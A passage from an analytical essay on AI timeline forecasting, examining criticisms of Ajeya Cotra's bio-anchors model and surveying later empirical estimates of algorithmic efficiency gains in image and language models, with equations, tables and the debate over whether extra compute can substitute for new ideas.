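The blogger nostalgebraist mainly criticised Cotra's reliance on Moore's law, the trend of cheaper computing. He also objected, in an aside that Astral Codex Ten quotes, that her forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about ImageNet classifiers. He welcomed her openness about how she had divided her time, but thought she had spent it on the wrong things.

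He is nearly right about the evidence. Cotra also had the solver record, but it came from the same paper, and she knew Grace's results mainly through Christiano. She could have given more weight to the translation figures, which would have shortened her estimate of the halving time. Getting more data would have required new research. Hernandez and Brown suggested getting it by using scaling laws to estimate how much larger an old model would have to be to match a new one, without training the larger model.

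In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra for using single values for how fast algorithms improve and compute prices fall, while using a probability distribution for the compute required in 2020. He thought both rates should have been distributions that change over time, and that fixing them made the model overconfident. He also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. He says he collected his disagreements before finding that they led to earlier dates.

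Using a fixed halving time understates the uncertainty. If the true value could be anything from 16 months to three years, the requirement would fall by between two and 4.5 orders of magnitude over 20 years, ignoring the ceilings. The difference of 2.5 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 300. At Cotra's rates, an error of that size in the starting requirement would shift the date by about six years.

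She did publish a conservative and an aggressive forecast alongside her best guess, with a spreadsheet in which readers could enter their own values. These alternatives show that the date changes with the inputs, but they have no probabilities attached, so they don't widen the distribution behind her headline numbers. Astral Codex Ten suggests that if she had used distributions for these inputs, a formal sensitivity analysis could have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress, and that the model would have given more weight to very early dates.

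### How far the halving time meets the objection

If Yudkowsky's objection is only that required compute falls faster than Cotra assumed, using a shorter halving time would address it. The translation results were already a reason to use a shorter one in 2020, and later measurements have strengthened that reason. A forecast that makes this change should also raise the ceilings.

She can partly answer the claim that the requirement falls in jumps. A steady rate can fairly summarize many separate inventions. GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain amounts to two halvings at once, yet the record from 2012 to 2019 looks regular. Her definition of a year's requirement also allows for inventions that a well-funded team would soon make. Neither point accounts for a rare and very large change of method. By Yudkowsky's account, the move from simulated evolution to gradient descent saved about ten orders of magnitude,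 twice as many as her highest ceiling allows.

The halving time does not answer the claim that nobody knows how much compute AGI requires at any level of algorithmic knowledge. If the true requirement in 2020 was a thousand times lower than the medium-horizon anchor, the estimate for 2040 would still be a thousand times too high, even with a perfectly measured halving time.

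## Measured efficiency trends since 2020

Researchers have measured the fall in required compute several times since Cotra wrote her report, and nearly all their central estimates of its rate are higher than hers. Her halving times ranged from two to three and a half years, while most of the later ones are between two and nine months. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers measured different things, only some of which matter for an AI that nobody has built yet.

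### Why a fixed threshold is not enough

Hernandez and Brown retrained successive designs to one fixed accuracy. This method requires few assumptions, but its result depends on the accuracy chosen. If the target is easy, an old design can reach it with a little more compute, so newer designs seem to save little. If the target is close to today's best accuracy, the old design may need so much more compute that the measured saving has no clear limit. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the measured pace could vary by around a factor of ten between an easy threshold and a hard one.

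Retraining can also make old designs look better than they were, because they now run on software libraries that their inventors didn't have. New designs can look bad when testers shrink them to past compute budgets. When Andrej Karpathy shrank a modern image model to match the compute of a 1989 handwriting-recognition network, it performed poorly.

Erdil and Besiroglu therefore took more than a hundred image classifiers as their builders had published them, and used a statistical model to separate the effects of algorithms, compute and data. They defined effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, as

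C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

They defined effective data in the same way and assumed that accuracy rises with both along an S-shaped curve. In their fit, α_year is 0.159 and α_compute is 0.154, so one year of progress raised accuracy about as much as one extra unit of ln(compute), or a little less than tripling the compute.

Epoch AI's 0.75-year estimate comes from this work, which found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a given level of performance halved every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months). That is a 2.5x efficiency gain per year. Nearly all the gain came from better use of compute, and the work found no clear trend in how well the classifiers used their training images.

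### A scaling law with a term for the year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same idea to language, which is closer to the broad abilities that a forecast of AGI is about. They started from a scaling law for models of a single design:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text, while A, B, α and β are constants estimated from data. The loss falls as a developer adds parameters or text. (The original law also includes a minimum loss. Ho and colleagues left it out because their data couldn't determine it, and found that this hardly changed the result.)

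They then let each year of progress shrink both terms, with t as the number of years since a base year:

L = (A/N^α) · e^(−a·t) + (B/D^β) · e^(−b·t)

Here a and b describe how much models improve over time when their size and data stay the same. Fitting the equation to models of many sizes and dates gives all the constants at once.

The last step converts progress into compute. One year multiplies the second term by e^(−b). A developer who wanted the same improvement from more text alone would have to multiply D by e^(b/β). Better algorithms therefore double the effective amount of data every T_D years, and a similar calculation gives the doubling time for parameters:

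T_D = (β/b) · ln 2 and T_N = (α/a) · ln 2

Training compute is roughly 6·N·D, so the two growth rates add up, and the halving time T_C of required compute follows from

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, required compute would halve every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues analyzed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gives 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

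At this rate, algorithmic efficiency would improve about 22,000-fold over the nine years from 2014. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so it accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues advise caution about the 22,000-fold figure because no pair of models in their data shows a gain that large.

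The Transformer, the most famous invention of the period, reduced required compute by an estimated factor of 7 (95% interval 3 to 46), equivalent to almost two years of average progress and a fifth of the total gain. This suggests that large inventions matter but don't account for most of the trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) instead attributes most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with the amount of compute.

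### What a residual can hide

None of these methods measures algorithmic progress directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this approach to how economists measure technical progress, as the growth in output that capital and labour don't explain. Any error in the equation therefore ends up in the estimate of progress.

Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill examined this assumption in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). If the developers with the most data also have the best algorithms, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low.

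The published rate of progress could also be too high. The fitted value of β, the benefit of extra data, is around 0.04, but experiments that keep the algorithms fixed suggest a much higher value. Since the rate of progress is b divided by β, underestimating β makes progress look too fast. Whitfill's first rough estimate is that the published rate is about nine times too high. Correcting for this would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to 6.3 years, longer than any in Cotra's report.

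This is the most serious challenge to the claim that she was too slow. Whitfill doesn't seem to treat the factor of nine as settled, since he, Snodin and Becker also published an estimate of 3x a year in 2025, with a 95% interval from 2x to 40x. A more convincing answer would need to measure how much compute helps models that share the same algorithms.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with a different measure of ability. AI models soon reach the top score on any one benchmark, or standard test, which makes long trends hard to follow. The team combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the equation

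score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of the model, D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α_b controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

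The team then related capability to training compute F:

C_m = k · ln F + b

In this equation, b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data, and k for the capability gained from more compute. They estimated k within three families of models from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), each trained in several sizes with a single recipe. Because each family's recipe is fixed, differences in algorithms can't distort k in the way Whitfill described.

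The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so required compute fell about sixfold a year. However, each family has only four models, and the estimates vary widely between families. LLaMA 2 implies 4x a year and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20x, because with a lower k, less of the observed improvement is due to compute and more to algorithms. The full range is 1x (no progress) to 50x.

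Ho and colleagues also looked at the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones. This raises the central estimate to 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x. The most capable model isn't always the most efficient, because a developer can make up for mediocre algorithms with a very large budget.

### The smallest training run that reaches a score

A simpler method is to choose a score and track the least compute any model has used to reach it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, then drew a trend line through them. The compute required fell 16-fold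 a year on the median line, and almost 60-fold a year in an average using weights he chose.

The lines vary so much that neither number deserves much confidence. The fall was about 2x a year at an index score of 50, based on two models, and about 30,000x a year at a score of 45. xAI's Grok 3 set the first record at 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it about a week later with far less estimated compute. Scher acknowledges that algorithms didn't improve tenfold in that week.

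The method also selects the lowest compute estimates, including those that are low by mistake. An early version of the analysis gave 200x because of a couple of wrong entries in the database.

Scher's comparison of two models from one developer is more reassuring. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and used about a tenth as much training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year.

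In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first attributed the high estimates to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Scher removed both models and still got 16× and 44×, and Shah withdrew the claim.

He maintained that the method overstates progress, since newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or trained on their questions. But he agreed that 3x a year is too low for this kind of progress. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match a recent DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold over the following year, while Shah predicted about 13-fold. Scher's overall estimate is also 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

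### Estimates from 2026

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its regression separates the effects of compute, progress shared across the field, the advantages of particular developers, and factors specific to each model.

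Shared progress reduced required compute 7.5-fold between the first and last periods in the data. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so required compute fell about 3.5-fold per year, halving about every seven months. A steady rate describes these results poorly because the regression places the whole gain before the middle period (late 2023 to mid-2024). The estimates are too imprecise to show that progress stopped after that.

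In the same data, efficiency gains appear much larger at the bottom of the scale than at the top. Training compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models of the first and last periods, and that growth was more than enough to explain the whole improvement in the score. At a low fixed score, major developers cut the compute needed by a factor of 50, or close to 8,000 when smaller developers are included. The compute figures for the largest commercial models are rough outside estimates, but dropping the least certain ones didn't change the pattern.

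Anson Ho, the first author of both *Algorithmic progress in language models* and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is that training efficiency improves 10x a year when the stages after the main run are included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thinks it matters that different methods all allow for fast progress. One of his examples is gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025 that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores far higher on a test of general knowledge. The comparison suggests a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

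Much of the work published in 2026 reuses older measurements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x a year from a 2024 study, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools several estimates, including the 9-month and 8.4-month halving times. The 8.4-month estimate is based on language models from 2023 or earlier, before developers began training models to reason at length.

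### Evidence from prices

Developers rarely publish their training compute, but they do publish their prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the cost of running models on benchmarks and found that the price of a given score fell by 5x to 10x a year. They then tried to isolate the contribution of algorithms. They kept only open models, which anyone can download and offer as a service, to reduce the effect of changing profit margins. After they also divided out the drop in hardware prices, the remaining fall was about 3x a year.

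The price of reaching a given benchmark score can fall without any gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose it drops eightfold in a year. If lower margins account for a factor of 2 and cheaper hardware for a factor of 1.3, better algorithms account for only about a factor of 3.

Even that threefold drop applies to the compute needed to run a model, whereas Cotra's forecast depends on the compute needed to train one. A developer can trade one for the other by training a small model for much longer than usual, so that it matches a larger model but costs less to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites figures from Villalobos and Atkinson showing that a tenfold cut in running compute takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

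Prices per token, the unit of text that sellers charge for, are even less reliable as a measure. They have fallen by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the benchmark and the score required. A newer model may also use many more tokens to answer the same question. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the cost of the whole test. By this measure, the cost of running the best models available at the time rose by 3x to 18x a year, because those models are larger and reason for longer.

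*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the price-based estimate with two others that nearly match it: the eight-month halving time for language models and a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the eight-month figure describes the main training run of models up to 2023, the price-based estimate describes the cost of running finished models, and Amodei's estimate is informal.

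### The estimates together

The table converts every estimate into both units. Brackets hold the published interval or range where there is one.

| Source | What it covers | Halving time in months | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers from 2012 | 9 (4 to 25) | 2.5x (1.4x to 8x) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Main training run of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7x (1.8x to 6.3x) |
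| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined index, most capable models | 4.6 (2.1 to no halving) | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined index, most efficient models | 3.8 (2.3 to 7.6) | 9x (3x to 40x) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prices of open models, adjusted for hardware | 7.6 | 3x |
| MIRI | Least compute for a given score, 2023 to 2025 | 2 to 3 | 16x to 60x |
| MIRI | Scher's overall estimate of catch-up progress | 2.8 (1.6 to 12) | 20x (2x to 200x) |
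| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022 to 2025 | about 7 | about 3.5x |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training | 3.6 (2.1 to 12) | 10x (2x to 50x) |

Cotra's average halving time of 2.4 years (29 months) implies an efficiency gain of about 1.3x a year. Most of the published intervals exclude a rate that slow. Whitfill's correction would lower estimates to that rate or below it, but only for the 2024 estimate and others that compare different developers' models in the same way.

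### Catching up and going first

The highest numbers in the table measure catch-up progress. Cotra's forecast is about an ability no model has, so it needs the rate of frontier progress, which is the gain that better algorithms give to the largest training runs at the time.

Catch-up progress and frontier progress can differ widely. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP and is the first to score 60 on some index. A year later, a competitor also scores 60 with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so catch-up progress was 20x. Meanwhile, the first developer repeats its 10^26 FLOP run with the newest methods and scores 65. If the previous year's methods would have needed 4 × 10^26 FLOP to score 65, frontier progress was 4x.

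At the frontier rate, a system that would have required 10^30 FLOP with last year's methods would now require 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP. The catch-up rate would give an estimate of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is five times too low. After three years at these rates, the estimate would be 125 times too low.

Catch-up progress is much easier to measure than frontier progress because both training runs in the comparison exist. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how last year's methods would perform with four times the compute. Nobody carries out that run, so researchers infer its result from a scaling law. Both papers by Ho and colleagues assume that a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every budget, so their equations treat the two kinds of progress as equal.

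Catch-up progress isn't necessarily faster than frontier progress. If extra compute brings little improvement at the frontier, old methods might need an enormous amount of it to match a new model, and frontier progress would then be very fast. Hernandez and Brown's comparison of early game-playing networks with AlphaGo was an example. For recent language models, though, there are several reasons to expect catch-up progress to be faster, and they differ in how they affect the compute needed to reach a capability first.

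Distillation is the clearest case of an efficiency gain that helps developers copy an ability but doesn't help the first developer reach it. A developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one, which takes far less compute than learning the same things from raw text. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. This 33-fold saving applies only to the second model, because DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and the two together took 103% of BERT's compute. The same limit applies to synthetic training text written by a stronger model. Competitors also learn from the first success that the goal is reachable, and sometimes how to reach it.

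Better data can also help the first developer to reach an ability. Ho suspects that data account for most of the measured progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved 10x a year, the later model should use compute about a million times more efficiently. He doubts that their designs differ enough to explain this. Between the two releases, developers moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected and often synthetic text. Filtering text or paying experts to write it doesn't require a stronger model, so it reduces the compute needed to reach an ability for the first time. A forecast that counts only FLOP leaves out the money spent on this work.

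Post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant or reasoner, also helps the first developer to reach a given capability. Ho's review lists an estimate that the early reasoning models gained about 10x in efficiency on difficult science and mathematics questions. The 8.4-month halving time excludes such gains, which is one reason later estimates of efficiency growth are higher. Nobody has a reliable yearly rate for post-training because developers publish little about the compute it uses. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3x a year without explaining it. Multiplied by 3x a year for the main training run, this would give 9x a year, close to Ho's guess.

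Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which makes their training look more efficient than it is. Scher's index uses each model's score at its highest reasoning effort but counts only training compute. In his Qwen comparison, the newer model took a tenth of the compute to train but cost more to run because it writes many more tokens per answer.

Running a model with extra compute can give it new abilities, which reduces the training compute that the first developer needs to reach them. The developer must still spend the extra compute every time the model runs. Scher thinks this running cost matters little for dangerous abilities, citing a study in which AI models found working computer exploits for about $24 each. Shah replies that the running costs are large enough to matter for the most demanding tasks models can now do.

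A rate for Cotra's forecast should therefore include gains from better designs, better data and post-training, but exclude gains that depend on a stronger existing model. The sixfold estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes closest, because Ho and colleagues removed the models they knew were distilled. Developers often don't disclose distillation, so the estimate probably still includes some gains from it. Adding the known distilled models back gave similar results, which suggests either that distillation matters less than Scher's figures imply or that outsiders can't tell which models were distilled.

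## Whether more compute can replace missing ideas

A halving time is meaningful only if old algorithms can match new ones with more compute. The concept of effective compute relies on the same assumption. If an old method stops improving at some size, no multiple of compute can substitute for the new idea, and a forecaster can't express that idea as a number of halvings.

For some problems the assumption is trivially true. A program could play perfect Go by searching every possible continuation, although this would take more compute than the world has. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses this example to suggest that working out how to do something often just means finding a way to do it with less compute, which Cotra's halving time already covers. He also parodies the argument by imagining a Victorian scientist who can already reach space by standing a ship on its end and climbing it,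 and only wants a more efficient ship.

A compute-based forecast has to assume how much compute would be enough, not only that some amount would be. If the compute needed for a given result halves every h years, a method that is t years old should match current results with about 2^(t/h) times the compute. The forecast assumes that this relationship holds for past methods as well as future ones.

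### Three tests from the history of AI

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky derived three such claims from Cotra's two to three years, and he believed none of them.

| Result to reproduce | Methods allowed | Extra compute | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of the language model GPT-2 (2019) | Designs from before the Transformer, and nothing invented after 2017 | about 2x | 1 |
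| Professional-level Go, as played by AlphaGo | Those of 2006 | 8x to 16x | 3 to 4 |
| Any deep learning result of 2021 | Those from before deep learning, around 2006 | about 50x | 5 to 6 |

The multiples follow from a halving time of 2.5 years. The 15 years from 2006 to 2021 contain six halvings, or a factor of 64, and Yudkowsky's rounder 50x corresponds to a halving every 2.7 years. AlphaGo came about ten years after 2006, or four halvings, for a factor of 16. GPT-2 came about two years after the 2017 cutoff, or roughly one halving, for a factor of about 2.

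With the eight-month halving time that researchers later measured for language models, the three multiples rise to 8, about 33,000 and about 6 million, which makes the tests much easier to pass. Some of the conflict with history therefore comes from Cotra's slow rate. But Yudkowsky's main complaint is that the methods of 2006 couldn't have used the extra compute, whether it was 50 times as much or 6 million times.

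In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov began publishing a way to train networks with several layers. They trained the layers one at a time to get good starting values, which kept the signals that adjust the network from vanishing or exploding as they passed through it. Even this method stopped working at around a dozen layers. Support vector machines, another leading method of the time, didn't keep improving as researchers added compute. Yudkowsky thinks one could have guessed early on from this that they would never lead to AGI.

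In the dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character answers that its model fits the past very well. Yudkowsky asks how, and leaves the character's explanation blank because he couldn't predict it, though he suspected that any good fit would depend on hindsight. He says somebody in 2040 will no doubt find a trend that puts everything since 2020 on schedule, but nobody in 2020 can tell which trend that will be.

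### An average rate, and a range for each algorithm

One commenter guessed that Open Philanthropy would call 2.5 years an average, with much faster progress on some tasks than on others. On that reading, no single counterexample can refute the model, but the model is also less useful, because an average over many tasks is little help in predicting AGI unless AGI is a typical task.

Cotra's reply relied on her definition of a year's requirement, which gives a team unlimited money for compute and two to five years to develop its methods. She thought such a team could have matched the GPT models a couple of years earlier with "somewhat more compute", and AlphaGo several years earlier with "significantly more", though she wasn't sure of the exact ratios. Her version of the test is easier than Yudkowsky's because it lets the team invent some of the later techniques, all of which he forbids. A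 well-funded team that began work on Go in 2006 might have discovered much of deep learning along the way.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, asked how far more compute can substitute for better algorithms. She doubted that support vector machines trained on the same data could match the best image classifiers, however much compute they used. She also asked whether chatbots like ELIZA, a 1960s program that answered with scripted phrases, could compete with GPT-3 at any size.

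Mark Xu, another commenter, answered that each algorithm has a range of compute within which more compute makes it better, and that returns diminish steeply above that range. He thought old and new algorithms perform similarly within the small ranges of the old ones. He guessed that with little compute, AlphaGo's method would give only about a factor of ten over the older way of searching through moves, though he said he didn't know if this was true. In his view, new algorithms matter mainly because their ranges are much larger, which lets performance keep rising with compute as it did before.

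Xu accepts Yudkowsky's point about 2006 but still tries to defend the forecast. In Xu's picture, the forecast depends on a regular relation between compute and the performance of the best method available for that much compute, so no single old method has to keep working at every size. Kosoy found this suspicious and asked why one smooth relation should hold across very different algorithms.

She also asked what Cotra's starting requirement, the compute needed to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, would mean if those algorithms stopped improving with scale before they got there. In that case, no realistic amount of compute would be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough, and that Cotra gave this about a 50% chance. Kosoy answered that she was asking "what does it even mean", not how much compute was needed.

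Xu might have meant an imaginary 2020 algorithm that keeps improving along the same curve and never reaches the end of its range. Kosoy saw two problems with this reading. The curve may not be the same for different kinds of algorithms. A forecaster would also need a scale of general ability that covers both people and programs to find where AGI lies on the curve. Kosoy called this scale a "real life elo", after the rating system for chess players. Cotra had used brain size instead, but Kosoy saw no reason to think that a brain-sized network trained with current algorithms would perform like a brain.

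Kokotajlo's number is a partial answer to her question. If someone believes 2020 algorithms would succeed with 10^35 FLOP, the requirement has an ordinary meaning and no imaginary curve is needed. The disagreement is then about whether that belief is true, which nobody can afford to test. Xu himself thought the main difficulty was estimating this starting requirement.

### Old chess programs on new computers

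Chess allows a direct test, because old programs can run on new computers. Paul Christiano commissioned one from Michael Hippke and described the results in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. They compared Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8. Christiano avoided later versions of Stockfish that judge positions with a neural network, because he wanted to compare only the compute that programs use while they play, not the compute used to develop them.

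With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 championship using about one-fiftieth of the compute the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of that compute by a factor of far more than 1,000. Software therefore contributed about 1.7 orders of magnitude and hardware well over three, so the software gain is near or below the bottom of Katja Grace's range of 50 to 100% of the hardware gain. A 50-fold saving over about twenty years means that the compute required halved every three and a half years, which is slower than Cotra's average.

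Christiano then asked the same question about playing strength in 2015 and got the opposite answer. Software looks far more important at that level, because the old programs basically can't reach it with more compute. Since both results come from the same two programs, the measured contribution of algorithms depends on the strength the tester chooses. Beyond some strength, better algorithms can no longer be converted into an equivalent amount of compute, much as Xu's picture implies.

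Charlie Steiner, another commenter, fitted a rough formula to Hippke's graphs by eye. It models playing strength as the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, plus a term for better software that grows linearly with time t. If compute grows exponentially, the yearly gain from compute shrinks as 1/t while the gain from software stays constant. Under this formula, hardware accounts for most of the early progress in computer chess and software for most of the later progress. Steiner expected other problems to behave differently.

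Carl Shulman, whose argument for the importance of hardware had started the discussion, said that new algorithms often work badly on old hardware, which suggests that programmers adapt their software to the machines they have. Steiner replied that in chess, modern Stockfish still beats historical programs given equal resources, except on computers too old to have the memory to load it.

The chess experiment is a limited guide to Cotra's forecast because it measures the compute used for playing, while she estimates the compute needed for training. But it does show that even if a modest amount of extra compute can replace missing ideas at one level of ability, no amount may be enough at a higher level.

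### What small experiments can explain

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides the fullest evidence on language model training. Hans Gundlach and his co-authors wanted to know which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models up to 2023. They defined an efficiency gain as a function of compute, f(C), rather than a single number. If the old algorithm uses compute C, the new one reaches the same performance with C/f(C). A halving time describes the improvement at every scale if f is constant, but if f grows with C, any estimate of the gain has to specify the scale at which it applies.

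The team began with ablations, which replace one part of a system with an older version to see how much worse the system gets. They used a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and measured the compute that each variant took to reach a fixed loss. Each change alone reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The largest gain, 1.87x, came from moving the step that rescales the numbers inside each layer. A newer way of representing word order gave 1.44x, and changing how the size of the adjustments varied during training made less than 5% difference.

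When the team reverted four parts at once to approximate a 2017 Transformer, the compute needed rose by only 1.33x, although the effects measured separately multiply to 3.55x. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine would run worse there than in its own car, so testing one part at a time exaggerates each new part's contribution.

The measured gain at this small scale was 7.9x, including the gain from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer. The LSTM, or long short-term memory network, was a leading design for language before 2017 that reads a text in order and carries a summary of what it has read. Published estimates for improvements the team couldn't test, which were better training text, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture of experts, bring the total to about 76x. The overall gain of 22,000x is about 290 times larger than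 that.

### Gains that grow with scale

The missing factor might come from inventions whose benefit grows with compute. To test this, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, on the same collection of web pages and fitted a curve to the best loss at each amount of compute. The older and newer Transformers had almost the same slope, so the improvements to the Transformer since 2017 reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale tested. The LSTM's slope was clearly shallower. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy loss threshold and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

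Their other scale-dependent change concerns how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published an influential recipe that put most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, the researchers who built the Chinchilla model found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. The two recipes perform alike in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but their performance increasingly differs beyond it. The team calculated the gain from switching to the newer recipe using a published scaling law rather than an experiment, and they don't know which recipe many developers used.

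Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable training run in 2023, gives the following breakdown.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| From the 2020 recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| Improvements that are the same at every scale | 2.6x | 12% |
| Together | 3,360x | 100% |

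A gain of 3,360x from 2012 to 2023 amounts to 2.1x a year, which halves the compute needed for the same performance every 11 months. Measured in orders of magnitude, this gain accounts for about four-fifths of Ho and colleagues' estimate, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better training text or many smaller inventions could account for the rest.

These totals rest on a long extrapolation. Judging by the team's training settings, their largest Transformer took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, almost five orders of magnitude less than the 2023 run. If the difference between the two slopes were up to 25% smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total would range from 485x to about 36,000x. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total throughout that range, so their larger share is more certain than any of the multiples.

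The LSTM might also have a steeper scaling curve if it were tuned as carefully as the Transformer. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They mention a precedent in which researchers long thought that an older training procedure was inherently worse for Transformers, until a later study nearly closed the gap with better settings.

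### Two curves with different slopes

The fitted curves show how a single invention can look like steady progress. With the minimum loss of 1.9 subtracted, the published fits are

early Transformer: L − 1.9 = 74.9 · C^(−0.089)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

To find how much compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer that used C, set the two losses equal and solve for the LSTM's compute:

C_LSTM = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) · C^(0.089/0.067)

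Dividing by C gives the efficiency gain, which is about 0.000077 · C^0.33. Because the exponent isn't zero, the gain has no single value.

| Transformer compute (FLOP) | Loss above the minimum | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.82 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14x |
| 10^18 | 1.87 | 6 × 10^19 | 62x |
| 10^20 | 1.24 | 3 × 10^22 | 280x |
| 10^22 | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300x |

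Every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 4.5. A researcher who compared the two designs only at 10^16 FLOP would find a 14x gain from the Transformer and badly underestimate its advantage at larger scales. The Transformer curve already assumes Chinchilla's recipe, so the last row includes both large changes.

The curves give a rough answer to Yudkowsky's GPT-2 test. For models of 2017, the team puts the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 77x. GPT-2 was later and larger, so an LSTM would probably need a higher multiple to match it. Cotra's rate gives only 2x, and even an eight-month halving time gives only 8x. Yudkowsky was right that the average rate fails here, though it fails less completely than his account of 2006 suggests. On these fits, the LSTM can match the Transformer at any loss above the minimum, but it needs more and more extra compute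 to do so.

That result falls between Xu's position and Kosoy's. An old method can become useless in practice without reaching a hard limit, because a shallower slope has the same effect at large enough scale. The fits also can't rule out a hard limit, because they come from small models and use the same minimum loss for both designs. If LSTMs level off at a higher loss, the last rows of the table would have no finite value.

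The usual way to measure progress treats capability as a product, C = A · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this equation misspecified, because algorithmic progress in AI has so far mostly favoured training with large amounts of compute.

### A rate that depends on the reference

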